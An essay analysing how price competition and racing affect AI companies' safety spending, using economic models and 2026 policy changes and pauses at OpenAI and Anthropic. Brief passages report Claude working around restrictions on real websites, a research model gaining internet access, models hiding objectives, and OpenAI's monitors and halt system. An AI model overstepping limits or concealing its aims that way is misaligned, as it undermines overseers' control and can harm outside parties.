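When Anthropic adds a free monitoring service, it earns no extra revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway, however much they like the service. Economists have applied this reasoning to product quality for decades, and it explains why a company may leave out a safety feature that most of its customers would pay for.

### The customer about to leave

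In 1975 the economist Michael Spence compared the quality a monopolist would choose with the quality that would be best for everyone. A company with a single price has to keep it low enough for its marginal customer, the one who would leave if the deal got any worse. If a safety feature is worth 50 cents to that customer, the company can add only 50 cents to the price without losing them, even if everyone else would pay far more. Therefore

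company's extra revenue = number of customers × value to the marginal customer

customers' total benefit = number of customers × value to the average customer

A company deciding whether to add a safety feature compares the feature's cost with the extra revenue it would bring, not with the total benefit to customers. It therefore provides too little safety when its marginal customers care less about safety than its average customers do.

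Suppose an AI assistant has 1,000 users and costs $8 a month per user to run. Half are price-sensitive users, who value the assistant at $20 a month and a new safety feature at $0.50. The other half are committed users, who value them at $24 and $5.50. The feature costs $1 per user, and the average user values it at $3. In the table, total benefit is the company's profit plus whatever users would have paid above the price.

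| Plan | Monthly price | Users | Profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | $20 | 1,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Feature for everyone | $20.50 | 1,000 | $11,500 | $16,000 |
| Feature, priced for committed users | $29.50 | 500 | $10,250 | $10,250 |
| Two tiers | $20 without, $25 with | 1,000 | $14,000 | $16,250 |

With one price, the company earns most by leaving the feature out, although including it would create another $2,000 of benefit. If the company offers a separate safer tier, committed users choose the $25 plan, price-sensitive users keep the $20 one, and the company earns more than it could with any single price. The two tiers also create more benefit than giving everyone the feature, because half of the users value it at less than it costs.

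Tiers work much less well for external safety. If the $1 pays for a filter that stops people from planning cyberattacks, and only the $25 plan has it, attackers will buy the $20 plan. Honest users also have little reason to pay more for a plan that sometimes blocks harmless questions. A company could offer a more expensive plan that funds safety research, since research can protect outsiders whichever plan an attacker uses, but each user could choose a cheaper plan and leave others to fund the research.

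Marginal customers can care more about safety than existing customers do. A hospital may refuse to buy an AI model until the risk of a data leak is low enough, so better safety would bring in a customer that a lower price would not. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) applies a similar idea to capability, assuming that each customer has a minimum quality below which an AI model is no use to them, so improving the model creates new demand. If many cautious buyers are waiting for safer AI, a profit-seeking provider could spend more on private safety than its existing customers would want.

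### How price sensitivity affects the safety budget

Spence's argument concerns a cost for each customer. For a fixed cost such as research, a formula that Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published in 1954 is more useful. It gives the most profitable level of spending on anything that attracts customers:

safety spending ÷ revenue = profit margin × safety elasticity

The safety elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when safety spending rises by 1%. A provider gains only its profit margin on those extra sales. Since that margin is 1 divided by the size of the own-price elasticity, safety spending is less profitable when customers are more price-sensitive.

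Suppose 10% more safety spending would raise sales by 0.2%, a safety elasticity of 0.02. A provider with $10 billion in revenue and a price elasticity of −1.4 would spend about $143 million on safety. With a price elasticity of −5, it would spend $40 million. The lower figure assumes that customers' response to safety stays the same. Customers who compare providers more carefully may start comparing safety as well as price. If both elasticities rose in the same proportion, the safety budget would not change.

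The safety elasticity may be close to zero for external safety. If so, a provider that cared only about profit would spend almost nothing on it, whether or not its customers were price-sensitive. A provider that also cares about outsiders pays for their protection out of its profits, and price-sensitive customers leave it with less to spend.

### Competition between companies that use AI

Tsoy studies private safety in a supply chain. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as the travel agencies described earlier. When the AI makes a mistake, only those companies suffer. The provider has no liability and no reputation to lose, so it earns money from safety only through higher fees. Everyone acts in this order:

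1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured in training examples, n.
2. Each company bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each company chooses how much further safety training to do with its own data, k.
4. The companies decide how much to sell, and customers' demand sets the prices.

Each participant anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards. A company's cost per sale, before the fee, is

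c = a + b ÷ N^β

where N is the total amount of useful training, a is the cost that remains with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If b is $1 and β is 0.5, accidents cost 10 cents per sale after 100 useful examples and 5 cents after 400, so each further example saves less. The companies' own examples count in full, but the provider's count for less because they are not specific to the company's business (N = k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1).

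Each company's target for N is the point at which another example would cost more than it saves. If the provider does more of the training, the company does less by the same amount. Total safety therefore stays the same as the provider invests more, until the provider's training alone exceeds the company's target, after which safety rises.

Competition makes this target higher than the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A company that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although for the industry they cancel out. In Tsoy's model,

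company's gain from a cost saving ÷ industry's gain = (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of companies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five companies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 3.5 ÷ 1.5, or 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each company aims for about 76% more training than would maximise the industry's profit.

That is too much safety only from the shareholders' point of view. Customers also gain, because lower costs lead to lower prices. Counting those gains, the best level of safety in this example is about 5% higher than the level the companies choose. This figure excludes any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

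More competition can also reduce safety. With γ and β unchanged, going from two companies to five lowers each company's target by about 22%, because each spreads the cost of training over fewer sales. The provider's incentive to train grows, since one round of its training serves every company. With enough companies, the provider's training alone exceeds their targets, and total safety rises again.

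The provider may still invest too little because it has to share the benefit. Suppose the provider could spend $300 on training that would save ten companies $50 each on their own training. The industry would gain $200. But if the provider and the companies have equal bargaining power, the provider collects only $250 through flat fees, so it does not do the training. Per-token fees make this worse because they raise the cost of each sale and reduce how much the companies sell. With these fees and γ at 0.5, the provider would collect only about $203. The ten companies would be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but each one bargains alone.

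In an appendix, Tsoy considers several providers and finds that a rival's offer lets companies negotiate lower fees but doesn't change how much the provider invests in safety, because another training example is worth as much as before. This holds only if companies find it hard to switch. If they could switch freely, competition would push fees down to the cost of running the model, and no provider could recover its spending on training. In Tsoy's model, price pressure therefore has no effect on safety until a provider can't cover its costs and leaves the market. A company that moves to an open-weight model also loses the provider's safety training, and generally ends up with less safety overall.

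The main model leaves out catastrophes and has a single provider, and Tsoy only sketches the case of several. The model also assumes that the companies are alike and that AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business.

### Standards, fines, subsidies and liability

Tsoy also works out how several policies would affect safety and profit, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profit |
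|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Same or higher | A moderate standard can raise the industry's profit, but a strict one may drive the provider out |
| Minimum standard for companies' finished products | Higher, if it exceeds what companies would choose | A moderate standard can help, but under a strict one companies may stop using AI |
| Higher fines for accidents | Higher | Lower |
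| Subsidies for safety training | Higher | Higher, at taxpayers' expense |
| Moving existing liability from companies to the provider | Same | Same, because fees rise to match |

A minimum standard for the provider can raise profits because it solves the problem in the $300 example. If the law required the training in that example, the provider would lose $50 and the companies would gain a total of $250. The companies would then do less training of their own, so the standard would save money without making their products safer.

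Moving liability to the provider changes nothing because the provider passes the expected cost on to the companies. New liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages training, but it also makes AI less profitable, which leaves less money for training. Safety improves if training can prevent most accidents.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how much liability would lead a single company to release a risky AI system at the right time. The condition is

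(total harm − company's liability) ÷ company's liability = customers' benefit ÷ company's profit

Suppose a safe system would earn the company $20 million and benefit customers by another $60 million, while an unsafe one would do $400 million of harm. The right liability is $100 million, because the company receives a quarter of the benefit and so should bear a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious. In practice, liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company could ever pay.

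### The pressure to be first

Companies that compete on price and quality may also race to reach a more advanced technology first. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this race on its own. According to a summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers its score, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

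Suppose two equally capable developers both choose a safety level of 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so it gets the prize with probability 0.45. If one lowers its safety to 0.8, it is sure to win and gets the prize with probability 0.8. The other then does better by choosing 0.7, and they keep undercutting each other. This result depends on winning being worth much more than seeing a rival win. If both developers benefited equally whoever won, lowering safety from 0.9 to 0.8 would only reduce their chance of a good outcome, so neither would do it.

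*To regulate or not* (2019) has no customers in its model, but it separates price pressure from the pressure to finish first by giving safe developers two handicaps, an extra cost and a slower speed. The extra cost matters if customers compare prices. If there is a prize for arriving first, developers would also feel pressure from the slower speed, even if customers ignored price.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed as the number of competitors grows. Above a certain number of competitors, developers race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

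Joining a risky race can be rational because a catastrophe would also hurt a developer that stayed out. Suppose the catastrophe would cost it $10 billion and the others' race carries a 20% risk. Staying out costs it an expected $2 billion. Joining raises the risk to 22%, for an expected loss of $2.2 billion, but also gives it a chance at the prize worth $1 billion on average. Its net expected loss from joining is therefore $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion from staying out. Such a developer might still sincerely want a law that slowed everyone down. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Bueno de Mesquita suggests this as one reason companies call for regulation.

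In this model, more money for each developer always speeds up the race. It makes the race safer when there are few developers, but more dangerous when there are many. By the same reasoning, if customers' price sensitivity reduced the money developers had, the race would slow down, but with only a few developers competing it would also become more dangerous.

### When a shared disaster restrains a race

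Fear of a common disaster can also hold developers back. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced developer gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on the size of that risk, h, compared with two thresholds:

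lower threshold = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g) × α

In this model, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the developers' top speed, α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If h is below the lower threshold, lasting restraint is impossible because both developers do better by racing. If h is above the upper threshold, a constant race is unstable because a developer could gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between the thresholds, both racing and restraint are stable, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

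In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When h is 0.9, two evenly matched developers earn 16% more if both slow down than if both race. But if a developer with a slight lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which favours slowing down.

The result depends on the developers being able to watch each other. If a developer can hide a new model before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival responds. For intermediate risks, restraint then survives only if the model can't stay hidden for too long. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper also by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a developer that stops can never restart. If developers have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection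 of a rival's decision to stop can at first make matters worse, because each developer prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that developers copy each other. Participants in the experiment were much more likely to develop unsafely if their opponent had done so in the previous round. They took somewhat fewer risks when the risk to themselves was highest, but this difference could be due to chance.

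### How much the race could matter

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to be first. In the model, three developers decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Customers' payments do not affect these decisions, so price sensitivity has no effect. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any one developer would destroy the future profits of all three.

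Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total risk of catastrophe before a developer will accept it:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because nobody could gain on the others and the industry would take the whole risk into account.

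| | Time to reach far-superhuman AI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down, two respond | – | 57% |
| All three race, with five times the share of computing power for safety | – | 54% |
| A common rule on pace | 69 months | 6% |

When one developer slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a convincing commitment by one developer would lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and a small slowdown by one developer has almost no effect on the rest.

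In the third row, a minimum safety standard makes every developer raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. They all put more into capability too, which cancels part of the benefit. A standard that works well against the ordinary errors in Tsoy's model could therefore achieve much less in a race.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not forecast real risks. The 75% starting risk comes from another group's worked example. Gan set κ so that the developers would devote half their computing power to capability, and this choice partly determines how much the prize matters. With a starting risk of 25% instead, the prize accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%.

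### Whether easy switching makes the race worse

Customers who switch easily put more pressure on providers to cut prices, but they may reduce the pressure to be first. An early lead is most valuable when it lasts. Choi and colleagues list several reasons it might last, including the cost of switching and the data a company collects from early users. If customers leave as soon as something better or cheaper appears, a late but careful developer can still win them over. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start cuts the share of computing power devoted to capability from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

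However, the OpenRouter customers described earlier respond far more to capability than to price. Customers who switch to the best model every few months reward whichever developer is ahead, even if no lead lasts. Easy switching would then lead developers to race repeatedly for temporary advantages instead of once for a permanent one, and it is unclear which would be more dangerous.

Competition can also make developers wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies with similar technology can either release it now or test it privately first. If private tests reveal little, each company may wait for the other's release to show whether the technology is safe. But if releasing first brings a large advantage, both may release too early.

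### When price-sensitive buyers reduce safety investment

The Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can produce aligned AI under certain conditions, including that consumers understand the risks of the products they choose. This understanding would help mainly with private safety.

Taken together, the models imply that price-sensitive buyers reduce safety investment when

- a precaution adds to the cost of every request, and rivals do not have to take it;
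- the customers most likely to leave value the precaution at less than it costs, and the provider can't sell it separately;
- thinner margins make each customer that safety attracts less valuable;
- the provider pays for external safety out of profits, and low prices use up those profits;
- prices fall so far that the provider can't recover its fixed spending on safety and leaves the market.

They do not reduce it, or may even increase it, when

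- mistakes cost the buyer more than it costs to prevent them, so the safer model is also the cheaper one to use;
- the customers a provider could most easily gain or lose are cautious ones, such as hospitals and banks;
- the provider can offer private safety as a dearer option;
- the law requires the same precaution of every provider;
- investors or founders pay for external safety whatever the provider earns from customers.

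## What AI companies have done with safety under competitive pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety policies to account for careless rivals, and in 2026 both held back some of their work after safety problems. To explain these decisions, they mostly cited competing developers and dangerous models, and hardly mentioned customers looking for a lower price.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

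OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new ones, also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

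In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a way to relax these requirements. If a rival brings out a high-risk system with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to

1. confirm that the risks have really changed;
2. announce that it is making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
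4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while honest customers still have legitimate requests blocked. But the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. If its safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. If every careful company did the same, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all of them. The third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

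Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews could reflect pressure to release quickly, but they don't prove that OpenAI was checking less, because it was also automating more of its tests.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It promised to announce any adjustment, and its detailed account of the pause in August 2026 mentions none.

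### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave up more when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped a promise from the original 2023 policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes that promise: Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

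The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites "a collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

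Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model for safety reasons only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
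|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | Match or exceed those protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
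| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The policy lists the first three situations, and the fourth follows from what the list leaves out. The fourth is the most likely because several companies have similarly capable models with different safeguards.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that is less obvious than the policy suggests. In Gan's model of a three-way race, the other two developers partly followed when one slowed down, and the risk of catastrophe fell. Anthropic withdrew the promise in anticipation of careless competitors, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

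In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. But that commitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could delete it. The board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body Anthropic set up to protect its mission.

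The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company review some of these reports, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand such a review. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, whatever its rivals do. These measures make it easier for outsiders to notice a bad decision, but unlike the old promise, they don't commit Anthropic to stop.

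### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work that August. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and blocked many research jobs until it could isolate them better from the internet. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

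OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to examine. If those systems report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If monitored work made up a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring would add 2% to the total.

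OpenAI probably lost few customers because of the pause. We estimated earlier that a model that is permanently two weeks behind loses about 10% of its use, but customers were already using Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company can slow its research more easily when it already has more customers than it can serve.

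Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, although agreement might be hard to reach. Later that month OpenAI paused again without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Training resumed with no live internet access. OpenAI also built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

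During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and called the most rigorous version an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Seven weeks later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live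 internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes some tests less realistic and has no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic.

Axios points out that neither company, despite its restraint, was stopping AI development as a whole. The leading companies have signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as accepting only one of the letter's measures, embedded evaluators, without waiting for the rest of the industry.

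### Where the pressure came from

| Decision | Effect on safety | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause, April 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards | Rivals' releases |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Ends the promise to pause alone | The race to build more capable models |
| Anthropic's relaxed data retention, September 2026 | Makes some attacks harder to spot for a time | Business customers who wanted confidentiality |
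| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Slow down risky work | Security incidents and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access, October 2026 | Makes evaluations less likely to harm outsiders | Incidents on outside websites |

Customers were the clearest influence on the data-retention decision described earlier, and they objected more to the terms than to the price. None of the companies mentioned a cheaper competitor when explaining the other decisions.

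Those explanations are biased evidence, because a company would rather blame a collective action problem than admit that safety work was hurting its margins. Price competition can also affect safety indirectly, by leaving less profit to pay for a delay. But if customers' price sensitivity were the main force, cheaper providers should show the least restraint, and they don't always. OpenAI paused twice while charging about half as much per token as Anthropic and losing far more money, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking skills of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

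Government pressure on Anthropic came mainly through its dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked three days after the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the policy deals with catastrophic risks, so the revision did not give the Pentagon what it had asked for. There is no direct evidence that investors demanded any of these changes.

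These cases don't show whether companies are spending less on safety overall, and nobody can measure this directly because no leading provider appears to publish consistent figures over time for its safety spending or staff. Even a published budget could mislead. If a company doubled its safety spending while tripling its total spending, safety's share would fall by a third. Staff numbers will also become less useful, because AI models now do part of the research. The share of computing power a company devotes to protecting people outside the company would be a better measure, if companies reported it the same way every year.

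### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares describes risks at unusual length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of them in a document of roughly 300. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also warns that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned.

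Such warnings protect a company from later lawsuits, so lawyers include almost anything that could go wrong. They describe how safety can help or hurt Anthropic's business, but not how likely the company thinks each risk is or how much it will pay to reduce it.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says any safety incident could be "significantly damaging to our business", whoever was at fault. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to protect outsiders, but the reason is weaker for the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic also warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case the public would bear the losses that insurers and shareholders didn't.

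Anthropic tells investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". A company that finds a problem and publishes it may therefore face stricter rules than one that never looked for problems. Beyond the lost contract, the Pentagon dispute may also lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

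Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which shows that price competition affects the company, but not that it cut safety work in response.

### Who can protect a safety budget

The filing also explains who controls Anthropic. Anthropic is giving unusual powers to two groups:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.
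- A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

An investor who bought every other voting share would therefore have only 49.9% of those votes and could not choose most of the board. Suppose that investor wanted to cut safety research and raise profits by $1 billion a year. Shareholders at an ordinary company could replace directors until the board agreed, but at Anthropic the founders and the Trust could refuse for as long as they kept their powers.

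This arrangement allows Anthropic to spend money on safety but doesn't require it to. The founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could lose interest in external safety. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Outside shareholders would also find it hard to enforce the Trust's terms against Anthropic in court. They would have to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The founders' company, the trustees and Anthropic itself can also enforce the terms.

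Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, decide whether the risk assessment for an individual release is good enough. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. This check is valuable because a company in a race will be tempted to make that argument.

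Sharma recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. A rough version is possible for Anthropic. Suppose it starts level with its rivals and they keep improving while it stands still. If use falls by about 5% for each week it is behind, it will have lost half of its use by the end of the delay, and an average of 28% over the whole period. Then

lost revenue = 28% × $17 billion a quarter = about $4.8 billion

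Over the same 90 days, about $17 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments would fall due. The company has far more than that in cash and available credit, so it could survive the delay. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the 5% figure comes from developers who switch easily, and even they take weeks to adjust.

The founders' votes and the Trust could stop shareholders from punishing the board for that loss, but they could not make customers come back or make investors buy new shares or lend Anthropic more money. Anthropic may need that funding if its growth disappoints.

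### Rules that would bind cheaper rivals

If a law requires every provider to take the same precaution, customers can't avoid paying for it by switching. A careful provider's own governance can't protect it from competitors in this way.

Some safety rules are already law, so a company can't weaken them with a board vote as it can its own policy. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company deals with the Californian and European rules.

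Anthropic wants more regulation, though not every kind. Lansing notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which was much weaker. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

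The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove imminent danger to a court, and organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

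Anthropic may be lobbying to raise minimum safety standards. In its policy, it argues that outside bodies should judge whether every leading developer's models are safe, and that countries should coordinate their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom". A company that believes it can't safely slow down alone has good reason to want a law that slows everyone. In the filing, Anthropic also tells investors that the rules it supports would apply to it and could slow its growth.

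Anthropic could also gain from safety laws that raise its rivals' costs. It already tests its models and publishes reports, so a law requiring both would add little to its own costs. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Smaller competitors might leave the market, and Anthropic could then charge more. However, Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would reduce this advantage.

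Both motives could be at work, but the effect of a law depends more on its contents than on why a company supports it. The leaked bill's power to block models would probably do little for either purpose. If the government could act only against an imminent catastrophe, the rule would rarely affect most developers, so it wouldn't make ordinary safety work more common or a cheap rival much more expensive. Overriding stricter state laws could even lower the minimum safety requirements, and would reduce costs for Anthropic and other developers alike.

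An American law that covered only American developers would give their customers another reason to move to DeepSeek or Kimi. Congress could also require American hosts of powerful open-weight models to screen requests for misuse, whoever developed the model. That would put some of the cheapest models under the same rule as Claude and ChatGPT, but it would not cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines.
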